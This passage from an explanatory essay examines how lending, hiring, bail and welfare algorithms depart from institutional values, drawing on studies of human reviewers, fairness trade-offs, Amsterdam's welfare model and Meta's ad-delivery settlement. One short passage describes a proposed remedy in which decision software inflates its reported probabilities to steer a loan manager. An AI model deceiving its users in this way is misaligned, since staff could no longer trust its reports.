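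People may also change their applications to suit the model. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo and colleagues treat this as one case of a general problem, in which using a model changes the data it will later face. Each applicant weighs the benefit of a better decision against the effort or expense of changing their details. The lender then retrains on the altered data, and applicants respond to the new model. The process settles if the lender reaches a model that best fits the data produced by its own use.

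Suppose a bank wants to lend to people with a true score of at least 600. Applicants inflate their scores by half the difference between the pass mark and 500. Each year, the bank raises the pass mark to offset the previous year's inflation.

| Year | Pass mark | Inflation | Lowest honest score that passes with inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 50 | 550 |
| 2 | 650 | 75 | 575 |
| 3 | 675 | 87.5 | 587.5 |
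| Eventually | 700 | 100 | 600 |

The bank ends up with the borrowers it wanted if all applicants inflate their scores equally. But an applicant with a score of 660 who can't or won't inflate it passes in the first two years and fails from the third. If one group finds it harder to adjust its figures, perhaps because its members can't afford advice, the gap between the groups will grow for a few years and then level off.

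The pass mark levels off only because applicants respond fairly weakly to it. If they inflated their scores by 1.2 times the pass mark's distance from 500, it would go from 600 to 720 to 864 and keep rising. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that the standard proofs that retraining will settle similarly require that the data not respond too strongly to changes in the model. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) found in experiments on a credit-scoring task that stronger responses made it harder for the model to settle.

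Retraining works better if the lender anticipates how applicants will respond. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) used real credit data with simulated manipulation to test a method that gives a range for each prediction and is supposed to capture the true outcome 90 percent of the time. As manipulation increased, ranges based on old, unmanipulated data fell well short of 90 percent. Retraining that allowed for the applicants' response came much closer, partly because it gave wider and therefore less precise ranges.

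### Why the records and the simulations disagree

Some measured gaps have widened after deployment, some have narrowed, and some have hardly changed. Simulations and theoretical studies more often predict widening, perhaps because of how researchers design them. According to Gohar and colleagues, a typical study proposes a model of how some domain changes, shows that prolonged use of a biased policy causes unfairness in that model, and then suggests a fairer policy. Such a study needs an example in which things get worse, so the number of these studies is weak evidence of how often that happens.

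Many of these models also leave out changes unrelated to the algorithm, such as the uneven rise in Cook County's house prices. Even a real feedback loop in a lender's decisions might affect the gap less than a recession or a factory closure.

However, the long records don't test the feedback loops very well. The assessor can see what a home sells for whether its assessment was too high or too low, so it isn't missing outcomes the way a lender is. The surgical models never influenced anyone's treatment, so their predictions couldn't affect later data. Barcelona Activa's decisions may well have affected who applied later, but the agency's records don't show that effect separately from the others. The theory could therefore be right about lending and hiring even though the measured gaps don't generally widen.

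Better evidence would require many more records covering long periods. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, notes that most audit research evaluates a model at a fixed point in time. Lenders could build such records from the kind of information that Earnest, the student lender, must now keep under its settlement with Massachusetts. They would also have to lend to some applicants they would otherwise refuse, in order to learn about that group.

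## Do algorithms stray further than the people they replace?

When an algorithm's decisions depart from an institution's values, the institution needs to compare them with the decisions people would make before it can judge whether to stop using the algorithm, because loan officers, recruiters and judges depart from their institutions' values too. An auditor who knows d(D, V), the distance between a system's decisions and the stated values, also needs d(H, V), where H is the decisions people would have made about the same applicants. A hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.75 falls short of the four-fifths rule, but replacing it with recruiters whose ratio is 0.65 would take the employer further from equal treatment.

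Drift by human decision-makers is an example of what economists call a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a bank, delegates decisions to an agent, such as a loan officer, who has different aims or information and whom the bank can't fully monitor. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, describe a loan manager whose prejudice costs the firm profit and a hiring manager who ignores the firm's affirmative action policy. They also note that agents can be inconsistent, citing evidence that hot weather and a local sports team's defeats affect judges' sentences.

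Some human decision-makers have private aims. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges who decide whether to jail defendants before trial. Just before a competitive election, judges who faced one were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behavior soon after the vote, and the rate of defendants' misconduct before trial hardly changed.

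### Lending with and without loan officers

The best-known comparison in lending has become less favourable to algorithms since it first appeared. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, studied US mortgages that government-backed bodies guarantee or insure. Because those bodies bear most of the default risk, lenders have little risk-based reason to charge different rates to borrowers whom the bodies class as equally risky. Black and Latino borrowers still paid significantly higher interest rates than others of equivalent risk, which cost them over $450 million a year in total.

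Fintech lenders, which rely on online applications and algorithms, had similar gaps to other lenders on loans sold to the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Among loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, their gaps were smaller on loans from 2009 to 2015 and on refinancing loans from 2018 and 2019. The 2019 working paper had reported less price discrimination by algorithms and no discrimination by fintech lenders in approvals. Liu's November 2026 literature review still describes the study as finding substantially less discrimination by algorithmic lenders.

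The evidence on approvals is also disputed. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) objects that Bartlett and colleagues estimated approval gaps of 7 to 10 percentage points without accounting for applicants' credit scores. Bhutta and colleagues used confidential records from 2018 and 2019 that included credit scores and the recommendations of government underwriting software, which can't use race or neighbourhood. Lenders didn't always follow the software, and they refused about 18 percent of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for White applicants. But among applicants with similar finances and the same recommendation, the Black refusal rate was only about 2 points higher than the White rate. A comparable study of the early 1990s found a gap of about 8 points.

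Even the 2-point gap may overstate discrimination. Lenders with the least strict standards had almost no gap, which suggests that stricter lenders were reacting partly to risks missing from the data, such as low savings. Bhutta and colleagues found no clear evidence that fintech lenders had smaller gaps than others. US mortgages are closely regulated, so human lenders may have had relatively little prejudice for algorithms to remove.

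Automation made a larger difference to small businesses during the pandemic. Under the Paycheck Protection Program, the US government fully guaranteed loans whose size depended on a firm's payroll, so lenders had no default risk to assess. But they had more applications than they could process and had to choose whom to serve first. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) follows small banks that handed their processing to a software company partway through the program. Before the change, 4.4 percent of these banks' program loans went to Black-owned firms. Automation raised that share by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that didn't automate.

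Part of the increase came from cheaper processing, which let banks make smaller loans and lend in areas where they had no branches. When the researchers compared loans of similar size to similar firms in the same places, the effect was still 4.3 points. The effect was larger in areas with more racial hostility, measured for example by racist Google searches.

A second test used about 280,000 applications that an online marketplace had sent to lenders almost at random. Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely than other firms to get a loan from conventional lenders, but there was no gap at fintech lenders. The researchers mostly had to infer owners' race from names and locations, and one of them worked for a document-analysis company that supplied some of the data. Still, the two tests had consistent results. Both examined software that checked payrolls and processed paperwork,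 so they are evidence about automating those tasks, not about using algorithms to predict who will default.

More accurate prediction can widen gaps between groups. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional statistical models with machine learning on US mortgages, about 10 million according to the researchers' summary for VoxEU. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning, and in the researchers' model of the market it increased the differences in interest rates between groups.

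Suppose an old model assigns a 10 percent risk of default to everyone with a certain kind of credit file. A more flexible model correctly separates these people into some at 6 percent and others at 14 percent. If three quarters of one group and one quarter of a second group are at 6 percent, the groups' average predicted risks become 8 and 12 percent. The second group then pays more on average, whereas both groups paid the same under the old model.

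The conclusion depends on the measure, since Bhutta and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that better models could slightly reduce gaps in refusals. The study also compares two kinds of software, so it is more useful to a lender considering upgrading its model than to one considering replacing its loan officers.

### Recruiters, tests and a model that explores

Managers often defend their discretion by saying they notice things a test can't. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined this claim at 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. Managers saw whether each applicant scored in the top, middle or bottom band, but could hire whom they liked. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15 percent longer than those hired without it, according to *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, NBER's summary of the research.

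The researchers then counted exceptions, such as hiring someone from the middle band while passing over someone in the top band. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions ended up with worse workers. If they had made those exceptions because of useful private information, their workers should have been better. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken. Their main measure of worker quality was how long people stayed, which matters a great deal in jobs with high turnover but is only one part of merit.

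*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compares recruiters with two algorithms, using applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company. One was a standard model that picked the applicants most likely to be hired if interviewed. The other also gave extra credit to applicants whose chances were more uncertain.

Suppose the standard model gives one applicant a 30 percent chance of being hired, with a plausible range of 25 to 35. It gives another a 25 percent chance, with a range of 10 to 40 because the company has interviewed few people with that applicant's background. The standard model ranks the first applicant higher, but the exploring model ranks people by the top of the range, so it ranks the second higher. If people with the second applicant's background keep failing interviews, the range narrows, its top falls below 35 and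 the exploring model no longer ranks them above the first applicant. Exploring in this way is a systematic version of the trial loans that would have corrected the bank's mistake about people with no credit history.

| Who picks the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
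| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The standard model did much better than the recruiters if the company values merit, but much worse if it values access for Black and Hispanic applicants. The exploring model did better than the recruiters on both, without being told to seek diversity. Both models also chose more women than the recruiters did.

These are estimates, because nobody knows how applicants would have done in interviews they never had. Li and colleagues based them on the results of interviewed applicants with similar résumés. This method would be misleading if recruiters were good at spotting promise that the data missed, but they don't seem to have been. The company assigned applicants to résumé screeners at random, and those who got past strict screeners did no better than those who got past lenient ones. A harder problem is that whether someone was hired depended on the company's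 own later decision, including any prejudice among its interviewers. For a small number of employees, the researchers also had performance ratings and promotions, and the models' scores matched these better than the scores of a model trained to imitate recruiters did.

### Comparing a judge with a model

Bail decisions have the same problem of missing outcomes, since a jailed defendant cannot skip court or commit a new offence outside. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) addressed this by using differences in leniency between judges who receive similar cases.

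In a hypothetical example, a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Of the lenient judge's 90, 18 offend. A model then picks the 10 it rates riskiest from those 90 and hypothetically jails them. If 6 of those 10 offended, 12 offenders remain among the 80 still free. If 15 of the strict judge's 80 offended, the model has done better with the same number of people in jail. The comparison works because the model jails only people the lenient judge released, so the researchers know whether each of them offended.

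Using comparisons of this kind, Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that a model could improve on judges' decisions. Judges seemed to treat details that don't help to predict behaviour as if they did. In later work that Courthouse News reported, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Even a perfect prediction of misconduct would not take the defendant's liberty into account.

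### Does human review restore the institution's values?

Institutions often keep a person in charge of the final decision, hoping to combine the software's consistency with human judgement. This helps only if reviewers can tell when the software is wrong. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 percent of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. A court that could identify those judges might do well to let only them overrule the algorithm.

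People can also follow bad advice too readily. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 Americans to choose three of five candidates to interview, in up to four rounds each. Two of the candidates were White, two were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and those four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so participants had to pick both candidates from one group and one from the other.

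Without advice, participants choosing for high-status jobs picked both White candidates 49 percent of the time. This rose to 90 percent when a simulated AI recommended only the White candidates and fell to 9 percent when it recommended only the non-White candidates. When the AI had a milder bias, which the researchers based on tests of real language models, the effect was smaller and participants' choices matched the advice almost exactly. Unaided participants selected about 75 percent of each group. With the most pro-White advice, they selected 95 percent of White candidates and 55 percent of non-White candidates, an impact ratio (the second rate divided by the first) of 0.58.

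The design probably exaggerates how far a recruiter would defer to the recommendations. The candidates for the third place were equally good, so participants could follow the advice without choosing a weaker one. Participants also had four minutes and came from an online panel, not from recruiting departments. But real shortlists also include many similarly qualified candidates, and even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced by them. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand shifted choices by about 13 percent against common stereotypes, though no single comparison was statistically significant.

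Professionals were much less obedient in a European experiment. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each made 12 choices between two real people, who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well the people they chose had done. Some received advice from a "generic" model that used sex and nationality and favoured men and Germans, others received advice from a "fair" model without those inputs, and the rest received none.

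Even when the software clearly recommended one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55 percent of the time. They followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one, although the researchers had told them which kind they were using. Without software, they had favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, while the discriminatory model turned it into a preference for men. Participants' stated preferences for certain kinds of applicant affected their choices about as much with either model as without one. Most would have earned more by always following either model's recommendations.

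So reviewers can pass on the software's bias and add their own. Participants may have followed the software more closely in one experiment than in the other because the candidates were different. Those in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment varied in education, income and interview score, which gave participants reasons to disagree with the software.

Reviewers can create a disparity between groups even if none of them is prejudiced. Albright (2023) studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent, apparently because judges had less to fear from a mistake that the algorithm had also made. But some judges followed the advice more than others, and the gap between Black and White defendants with identical risk scores grew.

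Geography could cause this. Suppose one county has 80 White and 20 Black defendants and a judge who follows lenient advice 90 percent of the time, while another has 20 White and 80 Black defendants and a judge who follows it 50 percent of the time. Overall, 82 percent of the White defendants and 58 percent of the Black defendants get lenient bail, though each judge treats both races alike.

Limiting the number of overrides may not protect the institution's values either. In an experiment on a standard data set, Tschiatschek and colleagues found that reviewers could have a significant effect while changing only a few recommendations. If a job centre's software offers training places to 50 of 500 men and 50 of 500 women, a reviewer who may change 2 percent of the 1,000 recommendations can take 10 places from women and give them to men, which lowers women's impact ratio from 1 to 0.67.

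Xu and Dean explore a more devious remedy, in which the software learns a reviewer's habits and adjusts its advice to offset them. In their example, a loan manager who hears that an applicant has an 80 percent chance of repaying acts as if the chance were 67 percent. The software could report 94 percent so that the manager acts as if it were 80, but the bank would then be deceiving its own staff. They also show mathematically that once a manager realises the figures are adjusted and responds strategically, the software can communicate only a rough range.

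### How the errors differ

A prejudiced loan officer harms the applicants that officer reviews, but someone refused at one branch might be approved at another. An algorithm applies the same rule everywhere it is used. This prevents the kind of inconsistency that Massachusetts alleged among Earnest's underwriters, but it also means that one mistaken choice, such as using health care costs to represent medical need, can affect patients across a country. Human staff would be unlikely to make the same error in every hospital.

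Uniformity also makes an algorithm easier to test. An auditor can send a model the same application thousands of times under different names, as in the tests of language models, but a recruiter would soon notice the repetition. People often can't explain their reasons reliably, and they may not record them. Cook County's assessors left no record of their manual adjustments, but Liu notes that the county has published the code and data process behind its newer model.

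A model can also be easier to correct than a person. In a test, changing only the hospital software's label removed most of its bias. Li and colleagues point out that there is less evidence that anti-bias training works in real organisations than in laboratories. But these advantages depend on access to the model, and vendors such as TalentClue may not disclose how their software works.

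## Does writing the values down prevent the gap?

Writing a value into a system does not always prevent the gap. Pymetrics built the four-fifths rule into its release test, but about a tenth of the positions that researchers later checked still had adverse impact on Black applicants. Leaving values out does seem to contribute, since several of the gaps in earlier sections opened where nobody had written a value into the system. The advertiser that wanted men and women to see its job advertisement equally used software designed only to get cheap views, and the prompt in the language model experiments included no explanation of what makes a good hire.

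A proper test changes only the system's specification. The hospital software is the most encouraging case because changing only its label removed most of the bias, but the test used old data. Meta's ad delivery system and a welfare model in Amsterdam provide evidence from real use.

### Ways to write a value into a system

The hospital researchers specified a value by choosing a better target. This works if someone has recorded an outcome closer to what the institution cares about. But a target describes one person at a time, so it can't express a value such as equal access for two groups.

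A lender can add equal access to its objective as a constraint or as a weight. Suppose it has three candidate models. The first would earn $100,000 and approve women at 0.78 times the rate for men, the second would earn $95,000 at a ratio of 0.81, and the third would earn $80,000 at 0.95. If the lender rules out any ratio below 0.80 and then maximises profit, it picks the second model, because a ratio above 0.80 earns no extra credit. If it instead treats each hundredth of the ratio as worth $500, it picks the first, because enough profit can now make up for a poor ratio. At $2,000 per hundredth, it picks the third.

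Developers can also reweight the training data. Suppose past investigators found problems in 40 of 100 applications from one group and 60 of 100 from another. If each of the 40 gets a weight of 1.25 and each of the 60 a weight of 0.83, both sets count as about 50. If the applications without problems are also weighted to count as about 50 per group, the two groups look equally risky in the data, so the model is less likely to rely on inputs that only reveal someone's group.

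Another method sets a different pass mark for each group. The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning* compares applicants from low- and moderate-income areas with those from richer ones. More advanced models predicted default better for everyone but did little to close the gap in access between creditworthy applicants in the two kinds of area. Lowering the pass mark in poorer areas narrowed the gap, but more borrowers there defaulted, which harmed them as well as the lender. Making both changes improved fairness and profit compared with current practice. US rules restrict lenders' use of neighbourhood in this way.

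Institutions can sometimes reduce a disparity without losing accuracy, because many models may fit the same data about equally well. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Suppose two models each wrongly refuse 100 of 1,000 applicants and make no other mistakes. The first refuses 20 good applicants in one group and 80 in the other, while the second refuses 50 in each. A lender that looks only at accuracy might pick either.

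To search for a less discriminatory alternative, developers train many versions of a model with different inputs, settings or random starting points. They discard those whose error exceeds some tolerance and keep the one with the smallest disparity. Upstart and its monitor disagreed about how much error to tolerate. When the search is large, the chosen version's small disparity will be partly due to chance, so developers need to check it on data that the search didn't use.

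A regulator can set a numerical target for an algorithm's results and let the firm decide how to meet it, as the US government did with Meta.

### Two groups and three definitions of fairness

Most of these methods need a measure of fairness, and sensible measures can conflict. Suppose a city checks welfare applications for mistakes. In group A, 20 of 100 applicants have made a mistake, and in group B, 50 of 100 have. A model finds 80 percent of the mistakes in each group, so it correctly flags 16 people in A and 40 in B. It also flags some people who have made no mistake, and the city could distribute these false alarms between the groups in at least three ways.

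| What the city equalises | False alarms in A and B | Share of flags that are wrong | Share of blameless applicants flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of a flag | 4 and 10 | 20% and 20% | 5% and 20% |
| Risk to blameless applicants | 8 and 5 | 33% and 11% | 10% and 10% |
| False alarms as a share of all applicants | 6 and 6 | 27% and 13% | 7.5% and 12% |

For a yes-or-no flag, equal calibration requires at least that a flag is equally reliable in both groups, as in the first row. Equal error rates require the second row, given that the model already misses the same share of mistakes in each group. The city can't have both. If p is the share of applicants with mistakes, t is the share of those mistakes the model finds and v is the share of flags that are right, then

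share of blameless applicants flagged = t × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

When t and v are the same in both groups, the result must be higher in the group with the higher p, unless the model never raises a false alarm or finds no mistakes. Chouldechova (2017) derived this relationship in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*. The similar finding about risk scores in the lending section is from *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016).

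The theorems don't determine which row is best. In *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (2022), Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues break broad values into criteria that someone can check. They find that some of these criteria exclude one another, and argue that people other than developers should help settle the conflicts. They also point out that some values, such as a person's ability to contest a decision, are hard to reduce to a number.

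### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam chose a definition of fairness before it used its model on real applicants. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a journalistic investigation by Lighthouse Reports, draws on the city's documents, code and test results. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants, find problems in a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform its caseworkers. The model, Smart Check, used 15 inputs, none of which explicitly recorded sex or ethnic background. It referred anyone with a score above 0.56 to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

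Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the people it flagged, with no consequences for those people. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False alarms as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
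| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests a bias against Dutch ones. The figures imply that about 47 percent of Dutch applicants and 60 percent of non-Dutch ones warranted investigation, so the model couldn't have satisfied every definition of fairness. Some of that difference may come from biased judgements. The city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation, and any fairness measure that relies on biased labels is also biased.

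The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. The algorithm wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30 percent more often than Dutch ones, and people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. The caseworkers' own process was less biased overall and, if anything, favoured non-Dutch applicants.

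Amsterdam then reweighted the training data by nationality, much as in the example above. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of false alarms. However, the gap in the reliability of flags grew, as did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants that the city had not tried to correct.

The theorems rule out equality on every measure at once, but a poor model can still be made more equal on several of them. If the model in the earlier example had raised 4 false alarms in group A and 20 in group B, cutting group B's false alarms to 10 would have narrowed both the gap in reliability and the gap in risk to blameless applicants. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes further than the theorems when it describes trade-offs between these measures as mathematically guaranteed.

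The City of Amsterdam listed equal treatment among the pilot's advantages in the Dutch government's algorithm register and cited its own analysis of the model's bias. The pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered all incoming applications. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. Investigations increased, but their chance of finding a problem barely changed. In November the city announced it would shelve the pilot.

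The training data explain part of the failure. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of the people they dealt with. The model therefore overestimated how common problems were, and the cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of investigations, but Lighthouse Reports found no such easy explanation for the reversed bias. The applicants may have changed since 2022, and with only three months of data, chance may have played a part. Because the reversal appeared as soon as the city began using the model, it was an initial gap that the earlier test had failed to predict rather than drift.

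### Meta's housing advertisements

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, which owns Facebook, alleging that the algorithms that helped to decide who saw housing advertisements relied partly on protected characteristics such as race and sex. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* calls this the first case in which the United States challenged algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. Meta settled within days. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, the company paid the maximum penalty of $115,054, gave up a tool that helped advertisers find similar audiences, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System.

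The system compares two audiences. One is the actual audience, measured in impressions, meaning the number of times someone sees the advertisement. The other is everyone the advertiser's criteria allow, weighted by how many advertisements of any kind they saw in the previous 30 days. For each group g, Eᵍ is its share of the eligible audience's impressions and Dᵍ its share of the advertisement's impressions. The variance is

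½ Σ |Eᵍ − Dᵍ|

Suppose Black, Hispanic, White and other users make up 20, 20, 50 and 10 percent of the eligible audience but receive 30, 15, 45 and 10 percent of the impressions. The differences add up to 20 points, and half of that is 10, so Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions between groups to match the eligible audience.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains how the system changes who sees an advertisement by adjusting bids. Whenever Meta can show a user an advertisement, it holds an auction. Each advertisement's value is its bid times the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a quality score. Suppose a housing advertisement bids $10 for a user with a 2 percent chance of responding and has a quality score of 0.05. Its value is 0.25, so it loses to a rival worth 0.30. If the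 system multiplies the bid by 1.3, the value rises to 0.31 and the advertisement wins. The system can also lower bids for users from a group that has already seen the advertisement often.

In January 2023 Meta and the Justice Department agreed on how many housing advertisements must have a low variance. Every four months Meta reported to Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta paid and the department approved. The table gives the targets and results for May to August 2024, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

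| Share of advertisements with a variance of | Target, 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less by sex | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| 5% or less by sex | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| 10% or less by estimated race | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| 5% or less by estimated race | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta had also met its targets in the earlier periods, sometimes narrowly. In late 2023, Guidehouse put the share of advertisements within 10 percent by race at 81.3 percent for the larger set, just above the target of 80.1 percent. The later figure of 83.8 percent shows that results moved closer to the stated value after deployment. Court oversight was due to last until June 27, 2026, and the Clearinghouse's copy of the docket, updated in November 2025, shows no order ending it early. But the compliance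 reports on the Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, stop at August 2024 and cover about half of the oversight period.

Guidehouse could check Meta's arithmetic but had no access to its internal data. Imana and colleagues ran a more independent test by buying the same advertisements with and without the system, which they switched on by labeling an advertisement as housing. They advertised products such as golf and hair care because Meta may reject real housing advertisements that buyers don't label. Each advertisement ran for a day on a $20 budget, and the audiences came from North Carolina's voter records.

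The system reduced the variance by race from above 10 percent to below 10 percent in all 18 pairs for which the researchers measured it, and to below 5 percent in 15 of them. The researchers had to estimate the eligible audience from the average results of the treated advertisements, which made those advertisements look closer to the target. Even so, the system brought advertisements that normally attract very different audiences to a similar racial mix.

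Across all 36 pairs, the system that made this improvement also reduced the number of people reached by an average of 9.8 percent and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.0 percent. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, fewer people in both groups saw the advertisement. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the advertiser's budget, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and at lower cost, so the target didn't require these losses.

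Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements in October 2023, which Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, called an important step for fairness. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair advertisement as housing, 43 to 44 percent of its impressions went to Black users. When they declared it as employment or credit, 55 to 60 percent did, close to the 60 to 65 percent without any declaration. The comparison used only one advertisement and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta did much less where no agreement specified how much it had to do.

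### What the targets left out

The settlement also permits results that few people would call fair. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a plain-language companion to the study, gives the example of an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, the advertisement's variance is zero. Meta could also satisfy the formula by showing an advertisement less to the group that sees it most, without showing it more to anyone else.

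Counting every advertisement equally could also let Meta meet a target by correcting only the advertisements with fewer impressions. Imana and colleagues examined nearly 33,000 political advertisements, for which Meta publishes data, and found that the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of all impressions. If housing advertisements are similar, Meta could meet a target of 81 percent this way and leave almost four fifths of impressions as they were. The researchers present this as a hypothetical and don't accuse Meta of doing it.

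Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that such omissions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They compare the instructions an AI system receives with a contract. A complete contract would specify what each party gets for every action in every situation, and economists have long accepted that hardly anyone can write one. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

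People leave gaps in contracts because they can't foresee everything, because drafting costs money, and because a court can't check some of the things they care about. Designers of algorithms face similar limits. A form with only 15 yes-or-no questions has 32,768 possible sets of answers, too many for anyone to decide in advance how to treat each. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, where a complete specification would have to cover every possible reply to every request.

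Human contracts work despite their gaps because the parties share customs and laws that supply the missing terms. A farmer knows without being told that rotten peas don't fulfill a contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose trying to build AI systems that can fill gaps in the same way. A bidding formula or a welfare model doesn't include that background knowledge. They also note that people's values differ, so even a complete specification would conflict with somebody's.

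Staff can also undo a specification. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest choosing the algorithm that performs best under the most damaging changes its reviewers could make. Without coordination, caseworkers who each serve a different part of the population could all make reasonable choices and still miss a goal for the population as a whole.

In *The dark side of public values in algorithmic systems*, Moats, Ruckenstein and colleagues use ethnographic fieldwork in five European countries to identify five problems with how organisations use stated values, including the narrowing of values and "value tickboxing". They report that invoking values can even produce the opposite of the original aim. These problems arise when people detach a value from local circumstances, from the staff who have to realise it or from other values. Scharlach's reply, *Finding the value of values*, argues that the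 difficulty extends well beyond public values such as privacy and equality. Amsterdam fits part of this description. The city narrowed fairness to one measure and corrected that measure only for nationality, and the pilot then produced a bias in the opposite direction.

### What an incomplete specification can still do

The same theory of contracts gives an institution a reason to write down whatever values it can. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that people often leave a contract incomplete on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate it once they know more or to let a third party settle disputes. An institution could likewise write down a first fairness target and expect to revise it.

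Even a provisional target makes failure measurable. Amsterdam discovered the reversed bias within months because it had chosen a measure and planned to judge the pilot by its results. Rotterdam, which also used an algorithm to look for welfare fraud, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code designed to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Either could have had a gap as large as Amsterdam's without knowing it.

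Because Meta's formula was published, outsiders could confirm that the racial variance had fallen and then work out what the formula missed. They could propose specific changes, such as counting people instead of impressions, setting separate targets for large and small advertisements, and forbidding a fall in total exposure. No targets were published for job and credit advertisements, so nobody outside Meta could tell whether it was meeting any.

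Someone also has to decide when to check the algorithm against the written values. Liu observes that audit rules usually require checks at set intervals or after software changes, so a change in the market doesn't trigger one. Colorado's 2024 law required an assessment at deployment, every year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the system, but the state replaced the law in 2026 with one that requires no such assessments.

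Writing values down has worked most clearly for the quantities that someone named. Meta's system reduced racial variance, but advertisers paid more and fewer people saw the advertisements. Amsterdam's correction nearly equalised false alarms by nationality in testing, but parents fared worse. These side effects were discovered because someone measured more than the target required. Amsterdam had recorded results by sex, age and parenthood as well as nationality. Imana and colleagues counted the people reached and the money spent, which Guidehouse's reports did not cover.

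## Why do institutions miss the gap or leave it?

Most institutions learn little about their mistakes unless, like Amsterdam, they decide in advance what to measure. A lender sees the loss when a borrower defaults, but it doesn't find out when it has refused someone who would have repaid, and the refused applicant usually can't tell whether the refusal was a mistake. So managers hear mostly about errors that cost the institution money.

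Buying the software makes this worse. Barcelona Activa could not see how its vendor's platform ranked candidates. Buyers also can't count on vendors to have checked their own products. Galdón-Clavell cites a review by Raghavan and colleagues, which found that 18 vendors of pre-employment assessments differed widely in how they validated their products and how much attention they paid to adverse impact. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Fair Lending Model* that US fair lending law binds companies that lend to consumers but not companies that sell credit scores. A bank may therefore have to answer for a score that only its vendor can inspect.

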